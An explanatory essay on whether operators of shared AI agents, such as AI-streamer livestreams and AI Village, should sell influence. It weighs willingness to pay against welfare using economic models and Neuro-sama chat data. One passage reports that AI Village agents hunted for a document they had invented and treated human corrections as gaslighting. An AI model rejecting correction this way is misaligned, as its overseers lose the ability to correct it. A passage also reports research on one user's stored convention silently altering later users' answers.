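# Who should steer a shared AI agent when influence can be bought

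## What is sold when people pay to steer a shared agent

A shared agent is a single AI agent whose actions, memory or output affect many people at the same time. One well-known example is Neuro-sama, a cartoon character run by a language model, which talks to a live audience on the streaming site Twitch. Viewers can type in its chat for free or pay to have a message highlighted. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a broadcast in which the agent was talking in general terms about its memory when one viewer paid to ask, "What do you remember about me?" The agent then switched to a new segment for everyone watching, in which it asked viewers for their birthdays and "remembered" them.

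Steering a shared agent means changing what it does next, by a prompt, a vote, a bid or a place in its queue. A payer is a participant who has bought influence over the agent, and a nonpayer is someone the agent affects who has bought none. Nonpayers can also steer if the agent picks up what they type, but on a popular stream this is unlikely. Ye and colleagues collected 20.62 hours of such streams, in which viewers sent 550,628 free messages and 838 paid ones, or more than seven free messages a second and one paid message about every minute and a half. Many of the free messages were cheers and jokes, but the largest group, about a quarter, asked the agent something or told it to do something. An agent that speaks aloud could plausibly get through all the paid messages, but not all the free ones.

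### How a shared agent differs from a private chatbot

A livestream has only one nine o'clock hour each evening. If the agent spends that hour on one viewer's request, it can't spend it on anything else, and the other viewers either watch the result or leave. Paying for a private chatbot hardly affects anyone else, because one customer's request doesn't change the next customer's answer. Private chatbots do share computer chips, so a busy evening can slow everyone down, but the operator can fix that by buying more chips.

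When an agent has memory, one user's instruction can also affect people who were not there when it was given. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested agents that keep one store of past interactions for all their users. In their simplest example, user A asks an agent with a hospital database how many patients there were "last year" and gets the right answer, zero. User B asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets two. The agent saves B's definition. When user C asks A's question, the agent wrongly answers two, and C sees no sign that anything has changed.

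In the experiment, the researchers wrote harmless conventions of this sort, let the agent store them, and then gave it later users' tasks that it had got right without them. Between 57% and 71% of the results changed. These figures don't measure the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors when reused and ran the agents on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They also tested a filter that removes personal conventions before the agent saves anything. It cut the rate from 57% to 6% where the shared store was a chat history, but only from 71% to 33% on one of two hospital databases, where the store also held program code.

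Nobody in that experiment paid for anything or meant any harm. How long a purchase lasts is a problem for an operator who does sell influence. A viewer who pays for one answer may also be buying a small change in the answers other people get next week, and neither the viewer nor those people will know.

Then there is the output. When users want different things, the agent has to favour somebody. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write this down as a sum. Each user *i* has a utility *U*ᵢ(*a*), which measures how well action *a* serves that user, and a weight *w*ᵢ, which is zero or more. Among the actions the rules permit, the agent should choose the one that makes

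*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

as large as possible. A private chatbot has one user and one term, so the weight makes no difference. With many users the weights settle every disagreement, and in this formula somebody outside the agent has to set them.

Leaving them unset does not give everyone equal influence. The same researchers tested 26 models and found that even leading ones often failed to prioritise consistently when users' instructions conflicted. They suggest that a model without an explicit rule may favour whoever writes most assertively, or whichever role appears most often. If they are right, an operator who refuses to sell influence still gives some users more of it than others.

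Economists call effects like these externalities, meaning costs or benefits that a purchase brings to people who took no part in it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for judging public spending, warns that when the effect is harmful, the price of the good will be too low from society's point of view and people will buy too much of it. Steering can also benefit others. A good question paid for by one viewer can entertain thousands. Shared memory can also help later users, and *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, a system that pools reusable experience across users while keeping each user's preferences separate. An effect on bystanders is therefore no argument against a purchase until someone has worked out whether it helps or harms them, and by how much.

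### Four things an operator can sell

Payment-weighted control is any rule under which a person's influence over the agent rises with what that person pays. The influence itself comes in four forms:

- A single prompt. A viewer pays $5 and the agent sings the song that viewer names. An instruction that reaches the agent, or reaches it more surely, because money comes with it is a tipped prompt.
- A place in the queue. Forty people have asked a town's shared agent to look into something, and the fortieth pays to go next. This is paid priority.
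- Votes. People who hold a certain crypto token vote on which pictures the AI artist Botto puts up for sale, and anyone can buy more of the token.
- A weight in the output. Two advertisers bid for influence over one paragraph, and the wording leans towards the higher bidder without dropping the other. Researchers have designed token auctions that do this word by word.

Buyers can count on different things depending on what they buy. If the agent acts on a tipped prompt, the buyer gets a particular act, and so does everyone else. Paid priority changes when the agent does something, so it mainly disadvantages the people who now wait longer. Votes may get the buyer nothing if the other side holds more of them. A weight in the output nearly always has some effect, though it may be too small for anyone else to point to the sentence it changed.

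One payment can also buy two of these at once. On the livestream described above, a highlighted message prompts the AI streamer and also skips ahead of the roughly four hundred free messages that arrive in the same minute. Human streamers sell highlighted messages too, but Ye and colleagues think that money mostly buys attention and status among other viewers, whereas paying an AI streamer buys "a handle on content generation".

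### Willingness to pay and welfare

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get an outcome. Welfare is how much better off the outcome makes them, measured apart from their wealth. An operator who sells influence learns something about willingness to pay, since nobody knowingly pays more than a thing is worth to them. Sales are a much worse guide to welfare, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people.

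HM Treasury tells its analysts that an additional £1,000 is more valuable to a low-income household than to a high-income one, and it supplies a formula for weighting the difference. A group's weight is the ratio of the whole population's median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, with both incomes adjusted for household size. A group with twice the national median income gets a weight of about 0.41, so £100 for that group counts as about £41, while a group with half the median gets a weight of about 2.46.

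The exponent measures how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. In an example from the UK's Department for Transport (DfT), which uses an exponent of 1, an extra £1 is worth twice as much to someone earning £20,000 a year as to someone earning £40,000. A higher exponent widens the gap. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and uses 1.0 to compare present with future benefits. It is well established that extra money is worth more to people with lower incomes, but economists can reasonably disagree about how much more.

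A high offer can therefore come from strong desire or from a high income. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) separates the two in a small model. A buyer has a taste *t* for the item and an income *y*, and *u*(*m*) is the welfare a person gets from having *m* dollars. Willingness to pay is the price *p* at which the welfare from buying, *t* + *u*(*y* − *p*), equals the welfare from not buying, *u*(*y*). If *u* is the natural logarithm, which corresponds to an exponent of 1, willingness to pay is *y*(1 − *e*^(−*t*)). A person with ten times the income and the same taste will therefore pay ten times as much. The model also includes a planner who weighs the buyers' welfare but sees only each buyer's willingness to pay, not taste and income separately.

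Much of the theory in favour of markets rests on assumptions that exclude this problem. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) sets out two standard results for divisible goods. In the first, each person's utility is the value of what they get minus the money they pay (economists call this quasilinear utility), and market prices maximise everyone's total utility. This model counts a dollar as one unit of utility for every person, rich or poor, so the result is a weaker argument for selling than it seems. In the second, each person has a fixed budget and no other use for the money, and market prices maximise a measure of welfare that weights each person by the size of their budget.

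The quasilinear model reasonably describes one person making a small purchase, since spending $5 on a livestream barely changes what the next $5 is worth to them. But it gives no reason to think that $5 is worth the same to two different people. An operator who adds up bids and calls the total "welfare" is assuming that it is, probably without noticing.

Honest reporting does not close the gap. If an operator asks viewers what an outcome is worth to them and charges nothing, anyone who cares has a reason to exaggerate. If the operator charges each viewer the sum they name, people have a reason to understate it. A truthful mechanism is a rule under which no participant gains by misreporting what they want. Such rules exist and are useful, but when people report in dollars, the rules can reveal at most what each person is truly willing to pay.

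### One hour, two choices

Suppose a shared agent has 100 viewers, and each hour it can either continue a community project or perform a stunt. Ninety-nine viewers would each get 1 more unit of welfare from the project than from the stunt, and each would pay $1 for the project. The remaining viewer is wealthy, would get 5 more units from the stunt, and would pay $200 for it.

| | Prefers | Welfare gain, each | Would pay, each | Total welfare gain | Total willingness to pay |
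|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 viewers | Project | 1 unit | $1 | 99 units | $99 |
| 1 wealthy viewer | Stunt | 5 units | $200 | 5 units | $200 |

The project yields more welfare than the stunt (99 versus 5), but total willingness to pay is higher for the stunt ($200 versus $99). Neither total accounts for who ends up with the money or how much it benefits them.

Five units for $200 is $40 a unit, against $1 a unit for everybody else. For these numbers to hold, a dollar has to matter a fortieth as much to the wealthy viewer as to the others. With the Treasury's exponent of 1.3, that takes an income about 17 times theirs, or a little under $700,000 a year if the others earn $40,000. With an exponent of 1, the income has to be 40 times theirs, and with 1.5, about 12 times. A large public audience could easily include someone that rich.

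Whether the stunt is better for welfare depends on the income of the viewer offering $200 for it. If that viewer has the same income as everyone else, $200 means 200 units of welfare, and the stunt is the better choice on both counts. With the exponent at 1.3, the two options tie on welfare when the viewer earns roughly 1.7 times what the others do. If welfare is the aim, the agent should perform the stunt when the viewer earns less than that and carry on with the project when the viewer earns more. The offer looks the same in every case, and a livestream's operator doesn't usually know what the viewers earn.

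The operator knows even less about the other 99. If they expect the project to continue anyway, they have no reason to send their dollar, so it never appears in the accounts. The operator could survey them, but HM Treasury warns that people's answers about what they would pay are often biased or inconsistent. It prefers evidence from what people actually do, and here the 99 only watch.

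## Deciding whether payment should count at all

An operator who can't tell whether someone pays more because of greater need or higher income could ignore payment altogether. But the agent would still have more requests than it could handle, and the operator would need another way to choose between them. Queues, votes and lotteries all have faults too, so the operator's first decision is whether payment is worse than the alternatives.

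### What payment does well

Charging for requests discourages people from sending ones they care little about. Someone with fifty ideas for the agent can submit them all if it's free, but at $5 each will submit only the ones worth $5 to them. *price system and distributive justice*, a defence of market prices on a libertarian website, gives the example of bottled water in an emergency. If the government holds the price down, a lucky buyer might wash the dog with water they would have saved for drinking at the market price. The essay adds that queues favour people with spare time, and that a lottery doesn't ensure that the winner has an important use for the prize.

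A fee also discourages idle requests and some malicious ones. It does much less to deter a troll with money, and it turns away people who would have given the agent useful help for free.

Revenue from paid influence can also benefit people who never pay. AI Village is a public project in which AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue shared goals while anyone can watch. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, puts the cost at around $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents working four hours every weekday, or roughly $115 an hour. The charity that runs the project asks for donations.

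The viewer who would pay $200 to replace an hour of the community project with a stunt would fund about 1.7 more hours at $115 an hour. The other 99 viewers would lose one hour of the project and gain 1.7, a net gain of about 0.7 hours. (A single agent should cost less to run than fifteen agents, in which case they would gain more.) But they benefit only if the operator spends the money on hours that would not otherwise have existed. If a sponsor has already paid for the month, or the operator keeps the $200 as profit, the other 99 lose an hour and get nothing in return.

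Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) model this formally in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*. In their model, the designer weights revenue by the good a dollar would do if spent on the most valuable cause available. When that weight is high, selling at the market price is best even if the designer cares a great deal about inequality. They expect markets to be the right choice in many settings, perhaps most.

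### When prices reach the people with the greatest need

The main objection to payment is that it measures wealth as well as need. How much this matters depends on how widely people differ in wealth and in need. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...*, Weitzman (1977) gives a formula for comparing these two kinds of variation.

A fixed supply has to go round a population. Each person has a need *ε*, measured above or below the average, and a number *λ* for how much an extra dollar is worth to them. Richer people have a lower *λ*. At price *p* a person buys

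*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

where *A* and *B* are the same for everyone, *λ* averages 1 and *ε* averages 0. Weitzman assumes that need and income are unrelated. The ideal is for each person to get the average amount plus their own *ε*, which is what they would buy if all incomes were equal.

Weitzman then compares two simple rules, selling at the price *p̂* that just uses up the supply and giving everyone the same amount. The score for each rule is the average squared gap between what people get and the ideal, so lower is better. Equal shares ignore need, and their score is the variance of need, *V*(*ε*). Prices respond to need but also to income, and their score is *B*²*p̂*²*V*(*λ*). Prices therefore do better when

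*V*(*ε*) > *B*²*p̂*²*V*(*λ*).

Suppose 100 viewers share 1,000 minutes in which an agent answers individual questions. Half the viewers need 14 minutes each and the other half need 6, and each half contains equal numbers of richer and poorer viewers. Let *A* be 20 and *B* be 10, which makes the price $1 a minute. With mild inequality, an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to the poorer viewers as to the richer ones (*λ* is 1.2 for poorer viewers and 0.8 for richer ones). With greater inequality, it is worth three times as much (1.5 and 0.5).

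| Minutes received | Ideal | Equal shares | Price, mild inequality | Price, greater inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, high need | 14 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Richer, low need | 6 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Poorer, high need | 14 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Poorer, low need | 6 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Average squared gap | 0 | 16 | 4 | 25 |

When inequality is mild, prices get much closer to the ideal than equal shares do. If inequality grows while everyone's needs stay the same, equal shares get closer, and pricing gives a richer viewer with little need more of the agent's time than a poorer viewer with great need.

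Even modest inequality can make prices the worse rule. With the Treasury's exponent of 1.3, the two rules tie when the richer half earn about 1.9 times as much as the poorer half. The ratio is about 1.4 in the mild case and 2.3 in the other. It could easily be above 1.9 on a public livestream with viewers in many countries, though their needs may also vary more than in these cases, which would favour prices.

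An operator can check this without knowing anyone's *λ*. Weitzman shows that prices work better when differences in purchases among people with the same income account for more than half of the variance in all purchases. In the example, these differences account for 80% in the mild case and 39% in the other.

The formula scores only who gets the minutes, not who ends up with the money, which Weitzman warns "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". It also assumes the supply of minutes is fixed. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023), a blog post, argues that the case for prices is strongest where a jump in demand increases supply and raises the price only a little. Money can't add a second nine o'clock hour to a livestream, but it can pay for more running time over the month.

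### Auctions, lotteries and mixtures of the two

Equal shares and a single price are only two of the possible rules. *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* (Condorelli, 2013) looks for the best rule of any kind. Suppose an operator has ten identical prompts to give out each evening and more than ten people want one. Giving a prompt to a particular person has a value *v* to the operator, which could reflect that person's need, the usefulness of the request or anything else the operator cares about. The operator can't see *v*, but bidding can reveal *w*, the person's willingness to pay. The choice of rule therefore depends on how the average *v* changes as *w* rises.

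If people who would pay more also tend to have a higher *v*, the operator should hold an auction, even if it doesn't care about revenue or about satisfying the bidders. Condorelli concludes that having some other goal is not in itself a reason to avoid markets. If people who would pay more tend to have a lower *v*, the operator would like to favour low bidders but can't, because then everybody would bid low. The best remaining option is to ignore bids and either draw lots or rank people by characteristics the operator can see.

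Sometimes the best rule combines an auction with a lottery. If offers up to $20 on some stream mostly reflect interest and higher offers mostly reflect wealth, the average *v* rises with *w* at first and then falls. The best rule is then an auction with a maximum bid, plus a lottery among those who reach it. If the average instead falls first and then rises, the operator should set a minimum bid, sell to the highest bidders above it and give away whatever is left by lottery.

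Condorelli assumes that the operator gets no benefit from revenue and that winners can't resell. An operator who needs money to keep the agent running should lean further towards selling. If winners can easily resell, the prompts end up with whoever will pay the most, however the operator first gave them out. A ban on resale is hard to enforce, because a viewer who wins a prompt for free can charge a stranger $50 to type in their request, and it looks to the operator like any other message.

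*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) studies inequality directly. Each buyer and seller has a private value for an item and a private value for an extra dollar, and a planner wants to maximise everyone's total utility. In a simple case from the 2018 working version, money matters *m* times as much to sellers as to buyers. If the planner can only set one price, the ordinary market price is best as long as *m* is 3 or less. Above 3, the planner should set a higher price because those who sell get more money, even though some sellers will fail to sell.

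If the planner has more tools, it can do better by charging buyers more than it pays sellers and giving the difference to all the sellers in cash. Everyone who wants to sell at the going price can then do so, and this is better than the plain market whenever *m* is above 1. Inequality can therefore be a good reason to depart from the market price without being a reason to give things away.

A shared agent's audience is mostly buyers, and the case for rationing is weaker for buyers than for sellers. Under the conditions in the working version, a planner who can pay out cash should never ration buyers, because the poorest people don't buy at all and only cash will reach them. Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* (2024) gives a simpler model in which rationing buyers can be right. In this model, willingness to pay is spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and everyone gets an equal share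 of the revenue. The best rule depends on how much an extra dollar adds to total welfare, on average, when it goes to people with the same willingness to pay. If that amount is never more than twice the average for the whole population, a single price is best. If it is more than twice the average for some group, then at some costs of supply the best rule offers a choice between certain access at a high price and a lottery at a lower one.

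Twice the average is a hard threshold to meet. Some people who offer little are poor, but others just aren't very interested, and they lower the group's average weight. Under the Treasury's formula, even people on half the median income get a weight of only about 2.5. For $5 messages on a stream, what people offer probably depends more on taste than on income, which favors charging a price. Akbarpour and colleagues expect wealth to matter more when the thing for sale is expensive and essential.

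They also describe when a free basic version makes sense. Everyone in some recognisable group must want the good, a dollar must do more for an average member of that group than for the best cause the revenue could fund, and giving the group cash instead must be impractical. The designer should then ration a free version of the lowest quality and charge for better ones. For a shared agent, that might mean answering a few randomly chosen questions for free and charging for a guaranteed reply.

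Some economists would object that none of this is the operator's job, since governments can redistribute through income tax. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) sets out the theorem behind this objection, which Atkinson and Stiglitz proved in 1976. If people differ only in their ability to earn, and if how much they work doesn't affect which goods they prefer, income tax can do all the redistributing that is worth doing. I would be surprised if many operators could rely on this theorem, because an operator doesn't set taxes and viewers in twenty countries don't share a tax system.

 

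All of these results also concern things that one person uses, such as a house or a theatre ticket, where a purchase affects other people only by leaving less for them. Everyone watching a livestream during its nine o'clock hour sees the same stream, whoever bought the hour, so the results are a poor guide to selling it, though they are a fair guide to selling answers to individual questions.

### Things that perhaps nobody should sell

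The economist James Tobin argued in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970) that society should distribute certain things, including basic necessities and votes, more equally than income. He accepted that a ban on selling votes blocks deals that both sides want, but still supported the ban because a market in votes would concentrate political power among the rich. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued more generally that different goods should be distributed on different grounds, with medical care going to those who need it, for example, and that injustice arises when people with a lot of money can use it to get everything else too.

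In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the political philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes two objections to putting things up for sale. The first is that it can be unfair, because poor people may be priced out or may sell under pressure. The second is that putting a price on something can corrupt it, as when someone pays a company to deliver an apology.

If everyone had the same income, the complaint about fairness would mostly disappear, but the complaint about corruption would remain. The corruption complaint seems weak for an agent that sings songs on request. It is much stronger for a town's shared agent that decides which of the problems residents report to look into, because residents expect it to start with the most serious, regardless of who can afford the fee.

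Weitzman lists food, shelter, legal aid, education and justice among the goods whose fair distribution people often value for its own sake, and admits that any line between these and other goods is somewhat arbitrary. Interfluidity draws the line by how much harm results when only the wealthy can have a good. That harm is small for designer handbags but can be great for food, water or housing when they are scarce.

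The standard reply is that a ban also removes gains from trade. Weitzman points out that if a government hands out ration tickets and lets people sell them, everyone is better off than under a ban on resale, because sellers prefer the money to the ticket. But the goods may still not reach the people who need them most. Dworczak and colleagues direct a version of the gains-from-trade reply at Sandel. They agree that prices can be exploitative in one sense: when many sellers are desperate for money, the price falls and buyers get more of the gain. To address this, they propose redesigning the market while keeping it open.

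This reply works well for ration tickets, where the buyer and the seller are the main people affected, but less well for a shared hour. If the wealthy viewer buys the stunt for $150, the viewer and the operator both gain, while 99 people who had no part in the deal lose the project. But a ban can also leave all 100 worse off. If the viewer paid $120 and the operator divided it among the other 99, each of them would get $1.21 for a loss they value at $1, and the wealthy viewer would give up 3 units of welfare to gain 5. So for an entertainment agent, much of the case for a ban depends on who gets the money, and Weitzman thought such compensation is "practically never paid". For the town's agent, sharing out the money would not answer the complaint about corruption.

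### What happened when a crowd steered for free

In February 2014 an anonymous programmer connected a Twitch chat to the game Pokémon Red, so that anyone who typed "up" or "left" could press that button for everyone. Twitch Plays Pokémon involved no AI agent, but it had the same problem of many people trying to control one character. More than a million people took part, and they finished the game in 17 days, compared with about 26 hours for one person playing alone.

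Aleta and Moreno (2018), in *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, used the chat logs to study what slowed the crowd down. On the third day, the crowd reached a path beside a ledge, where one wrong "down" sent the character back to try again. A perfect player could get through in under two minutes, but the crowd took more than 15 hours. The video lagged 20 to 30 seconds behind the chat, so people were reacting to what had already happened. Some were also sabotaging the game. Among the most active players, about 1% sent "down" more than half the time, and 7% sent it unusually often.

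The game could carry out only one command at a time and skipped many of the others. *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* (2019) explains that this amounted to a lottery in which each command's chance of being carried out was its share of everything typed. This gives a small group a small share of the moves, which may be fine for choosing songs but is bad for walking along a ledge. If 2% of commands are malicious, the chance of 50 safe moves in a row is only 36%.

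Players didn't have equal chances to steer, either. During the ledge episode, 46% of players sent one or two commands, while the most active 5% sent more than 25 each, so the 5% must have sent more commands in total than the 46%. Free access removed the advantage of having money, but players with more spare time could still send more commands.

Majority voting came later, after a puzzle had stalled the crowd for almost 24 hours. The programmer made the game count commands for ten seconds, soon cut to five, and carry out the most popular one. Players hated the change and protested with a command that repeatedly opened and closed the menu, stalling the game for eight minutes, and the programmer withdrew it. Two hours later a compromise let players choose between "democracy" and "anarchy". Democracy began when it had 75% of the votes on which mode to use (later 80%) and lasted until its support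 fell below 25% (later 50%).

Of nearly 400,000 people who voted on the mode, 54% only ever chose democracy and 28% only ever chose anarchy. The game was still in anarchy most of the time, partly because the threshold was high and partly because supporters of democracy went back to playing once they had won, while their opponents kept voting. Democracy was slower, but according to *Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022) it let the players beat the hardest challenges. One of these was an area with a step limit, where mistakes mattered more.

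A majority vote has a different weakness when people disagree about what they want, because it ignores how much each person cares. In the running example, the vote gets the right answer, 99 to 1 for the project. But suppose 60 viewers would each gain 1 unit of welfare from the project and 40 would each gain 5 from the stunt. The project would win the vote and produce 60 units, while the stunt would have produced 200. If all 100 viewers have similar incomes, the amounts they offer to pay would show that the stunt is worth more to them in total.

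AI Village tried open access with actual AI agents, letting any viewer post in their group chat from April to August 2025. Binksmith writes that "chaos ensued" and that viewers got the agents unstuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. Binksmith gives no figures for how often each happened, but says the help was useful because the agents of the time were too bad at using computers and making decisions to get anywhere alone. Once newer agents could manage by themselves, the team closed the chat because it wanted to see what they would do on their own and to be confident that they had come up with their strategies themselves.

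Charging for messages would not have solved that problem, because a paid suggestion spoils an experiment in autonomy just as much as a free one. A fee might have reduced the trolling, but it might also have driven off the volunteers. Closing the chat did not end human steering either, since the staff still set a goal, usually once a week, and typically send one to four more messages during the week.

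The agents don't always accept those messages. The village has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a day they spent searching for a document they had made up. When humans told them it didn't exist, they took the correction as gaslighting. An operator who sells influence over agents like these may not be able to deliver it.

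### Equal budgets

An auction can measure how much people care without favoring the rich, if everyone bids from the same budget. The Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a world where people's personal AI agents compete for shared resources. Each user would get the same amount of a virtual currency. Their agents would bid on things like computing power, access to data and high-priority slots for tasks, and people would get more of what they cared about by bidding less on everything else.

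The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody envies anyone else's share. After the auction, no user should prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Giving each user the same number of voting credits applies a similar idea to ballots.

In the running example, suppose each of the 100 viewers gets 100 credits a month. If the wealthy viewer bids all 100 on the stunt, the other 99 can outbid that with just over one credit each, and the wealthy viewer's $200 makes no difference. Someone who cares a lot about a particular hour can still win it when the others don't care much.

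Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they point out two weaknesses. People with more capable AI agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they win, so equal budgets don't guarantee equal power. The auction also counts only the people who take part, so it would need some addition to cover those who have no agent or don't want one bidding for them.

Dworkin's test is harder to pass when the output is shared. Two people who buy separate blocks of computing time can each be happy with their own purchase, but when 99 viewers buy an hour of the project together, a viewer who bid nothing gets the same hour and keeps all their credits. Those who spent credits would rather be in that viewer's position, so the division fails the test, and everyone has a reason to hold back and let others bid. Equal budgets also stay equal only while credits can't be bought. If the wealthy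 viewer can buy other people's credits for $1 each, the outcome of the auction again depends on who has more money.

### Questions to answer before selling anything

An operator should be able to answer these in writing before taking the first payment:

1. What is the agent for? If the aim is to observe it acting alone, or to have it treat people according to the seriousness of their case, selling influence defeats the purpose and the remaining questions don't matter.
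2. Who has to live with the result? A sale that gives one person an answer mostly concerns that person. A sale that changes what everyone sees needs a stronger justification, because the bids leave out most of the people it affects.
3. Do offers vary more with taste or with income? A survey that asks a few hundred users for their income band, matched to what they buy, is enough for a rough version of Weitzman's test.
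4. What will the money pay for, and would that have happened anyway? "Running costs" is too vague an answer. "Ten more hours a month, which we will otherwise cancel" is one that nonpayers can check.
5. If steering is free, who will do most of it? On Twitch Plays Pokémon it was the people with the most time to type, and they may be no more representative than the people with the most money.
6. Can a winner sell the prize? If so, a lottery or an equal-budget auction may turn into an ordinary market in which the operator earns nothing.
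7. How much damage can one bad instruction do? Where a single command can undo hours of work, the operator needs a vote or a human check before the agent acts, whether or not anyone has paid.

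## Selling single prompts: tips and message fees

The smallest piece of influence an operator can sell is one instruction. A paid message on a human's stream only has to attract attention. *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (2025), a study of streamers who perform through animated avatars, describes a Superchat as a message that stays highlighted for longer, in bright colors and special fonts. YouTube's *Turn fan love into instant support* describes it to viewers similarly. To sell steering of an AI agent, an operator also has to connect the payment to the model.

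### From a payment to an action

Wen, Seok and colleagues (2026), in *DLIOS*, describe a system that runs an AI music host on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. It handles what viewers send in five steps:

1. A viewer posts a comment or buys a gift, and it appears on the stream's page.
2. A script running in that page picks up the new item, discards duplicates and passes the rest on.
3. A program applies the operator's rules. It checks comments for set keywords, such as a question about how the host writes songs, and allows one reply every 30 seconds at most.
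4. Some keywords trigger a prepared reply. For others, the program writes an instruction that includes the viewer's name and sends it to a language model.
5. Speech software reads the reply aloud to everyone watching.

For the host's scheduled commentary, 95% of the model's answers took 1.9 seconds or less, and turning them into speech added about 0.4 seconds. Airtime is the scarce resource because the host can say only one thing at a time.

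In this system, a gift triggers an animation but never reaches the model, and only comments can make the host speak. The operator still hopes to profit from the free replies, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that viewers who get a quick answer are more likely to send a gift. To sell prompts instead, the operator would change the third step so that a message gets through when the viewer pays rather than when it contains a keyword.

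Neuro-sama's channel seems to have made a change of this kind. According to its Twitch page in April 2024, messages with 500 Bits or more would set off an alert, but Neuro-sama could not yet read the alerts. (Bits are Twitch's currency, each worth one cent to the streamer.) In the broadcasts that Ye and colleagues later studied, a synthetic voice read paid messages aloud and the agent responded. The viewer who asked what it remembered about them had paid 500 Bits, or $5.

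### Four ways to set the price

A fixed price is the easiest to explain, but the operator has to guess it. If it is too low, more people pay than the agent can answer, and if it is too high, some slots go unsold.

A minimum tip sets a reserve price, the lowest price at which the operator will sell, and lets people pay more if they wish. According to CI.ME's *Managing Chat Donations*, the streaming platform reads paid messages aloud and lets each streamer choose a minimum between 1,000 and 3,000,000 Beams, its own currency. Anything above the minimum is a gift unless the operator gives larger tips better treatment.

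When the agent always takes the request with the highest tip first, people who tip more get better treatment. On a busy evening, a request with a small tip may wait for hours or never reach the front of the queue. An operator who uses this rule should charge people only when the agent acts on their request.

The last option, a fee that rises with each message, discourages a flood of requests without asking anyone to bid. But the price depends on how many people have already paid, so a viewer who arrives late with an urgent request pays more than one who arrives early with a joke.

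### What viewers bought from Neuro-sama

The most detailed evidence on tipped prompts comes from Ye and colleagues, who surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12 and collected chat logs from eight broadcasts. They compared these with logs from two human streamers, Filian and Camila, who also use avatars and have a similar style. The hourly rates below are calculated from the study's totals.

| | Neuro-sama | Filian | Camila |
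|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of logs | 20.62 | 23.32 | 23.46 |
| Unpaid messages | 550,628 | 328,645 | 201,511 |
| Paid messages | 838 | 278 | 282 |
| Unpaid messages per hour | 26,704 | 14,093 | 8,590 |
| Paid messages per hour | 40.6 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Unpaid messages for each paid one | 657 | 1,182 | 715 |

Neuro-sama received more than three times as many paid messages per hour as either human streamer. Much of the difference comes from its busier chat. Relative to the number of unpaid messages, it received only slightly more paid messages than Camila did.

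The content of the paid messages differed much more. Ye and colleagues classed messages as "proactive" if they asked a question or made a request that could take the show in a new direction, and "reactive" if they commented on something the streamer had just said or done. About 85% of the paid messages to Neuro-sama were proactive, while more than half of those to the human streamers were reactive. That works out to about 35 paid attempts an hour to direct the AI, compared with six or fewer for each human.

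In Neuro-sama's chat, 1.59% of the people who wrote anything also paid for a message, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% for the two human streamers. All three rates would be lower as shares of the whole audience, because many viewers never type. Neuro-sama's paying chatters spent an average of $13.89 each if they subscribed to the channel and $16.04 if they didn't. Even if each of the 838 paid messages came from a different person who spent the higher average, the total would be about $13,400, or $650 an hour.

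The survey gives a different picture of why people pay. Some 42% of respondents had paid for something related to Neuro-sama, mostly on special occasions. Asked for their one or two main reasons, 81% of payers chose affection for the character and 77% chose support for Vedal, the programmer who built it. They could have chosen influencing the stream, but these two answers were far ahead. (The interviews don't settle the matter, because they covered fans' attachment to the character and not their spending.)

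Both findings can be true, because someone who wants to give $5 anyway may as well attach a question. But if many payers are like that, the operator could sell much less steering and still collect most of the money.

Some of the channel's own income supports this. Wei, He and Tyson (2025), in *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?*, report that viewers gave 84,904 gift subscriptions and 1,201,225 Bits during a marathon broadcast on January 1, 2025. The Bits were worth about $12,000. The subscriptions, which don't buy an instruction, would come to about $424,000 at the usual $4.99 a month, before Twitch took its share. A year later the channel had over 160,000 active subscriptions, more than any other on Twitch, according to Tubefilter's *It's happening*. But fans might subscribe less to a show they couldn't steer, and a small channel can't count on such devoted fans.

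### How far to trust these figures

Ye and colleagues also report a Gini coefficient, which usually measures inequality between people, of 0.24 for Neuro-sama and 0.35 and 0.41 for the humans. They calculated it from the total income of each broadcast, so it measures how evenly income was spread across broadcasts, not whether a few people bought most of the influence. If one viewer had paid for every message and spent $1,000 on each broadcast, the coefficient would be zero.

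The low figure also doesn't show that the channel's income is steady over a year. The researchers left out special events to compare ordinary broadcasts, but most payers in the survey said they paid during special events. The Bits from the New Year broadcast alone were worth nearly as much as the most that all 20.62 hours of logged messages could have brought in.

The study covers one English-language AI channel on one platform and compares it with only two human streamers, so it can't separate the effect of being an AI from the other differences between the channels.

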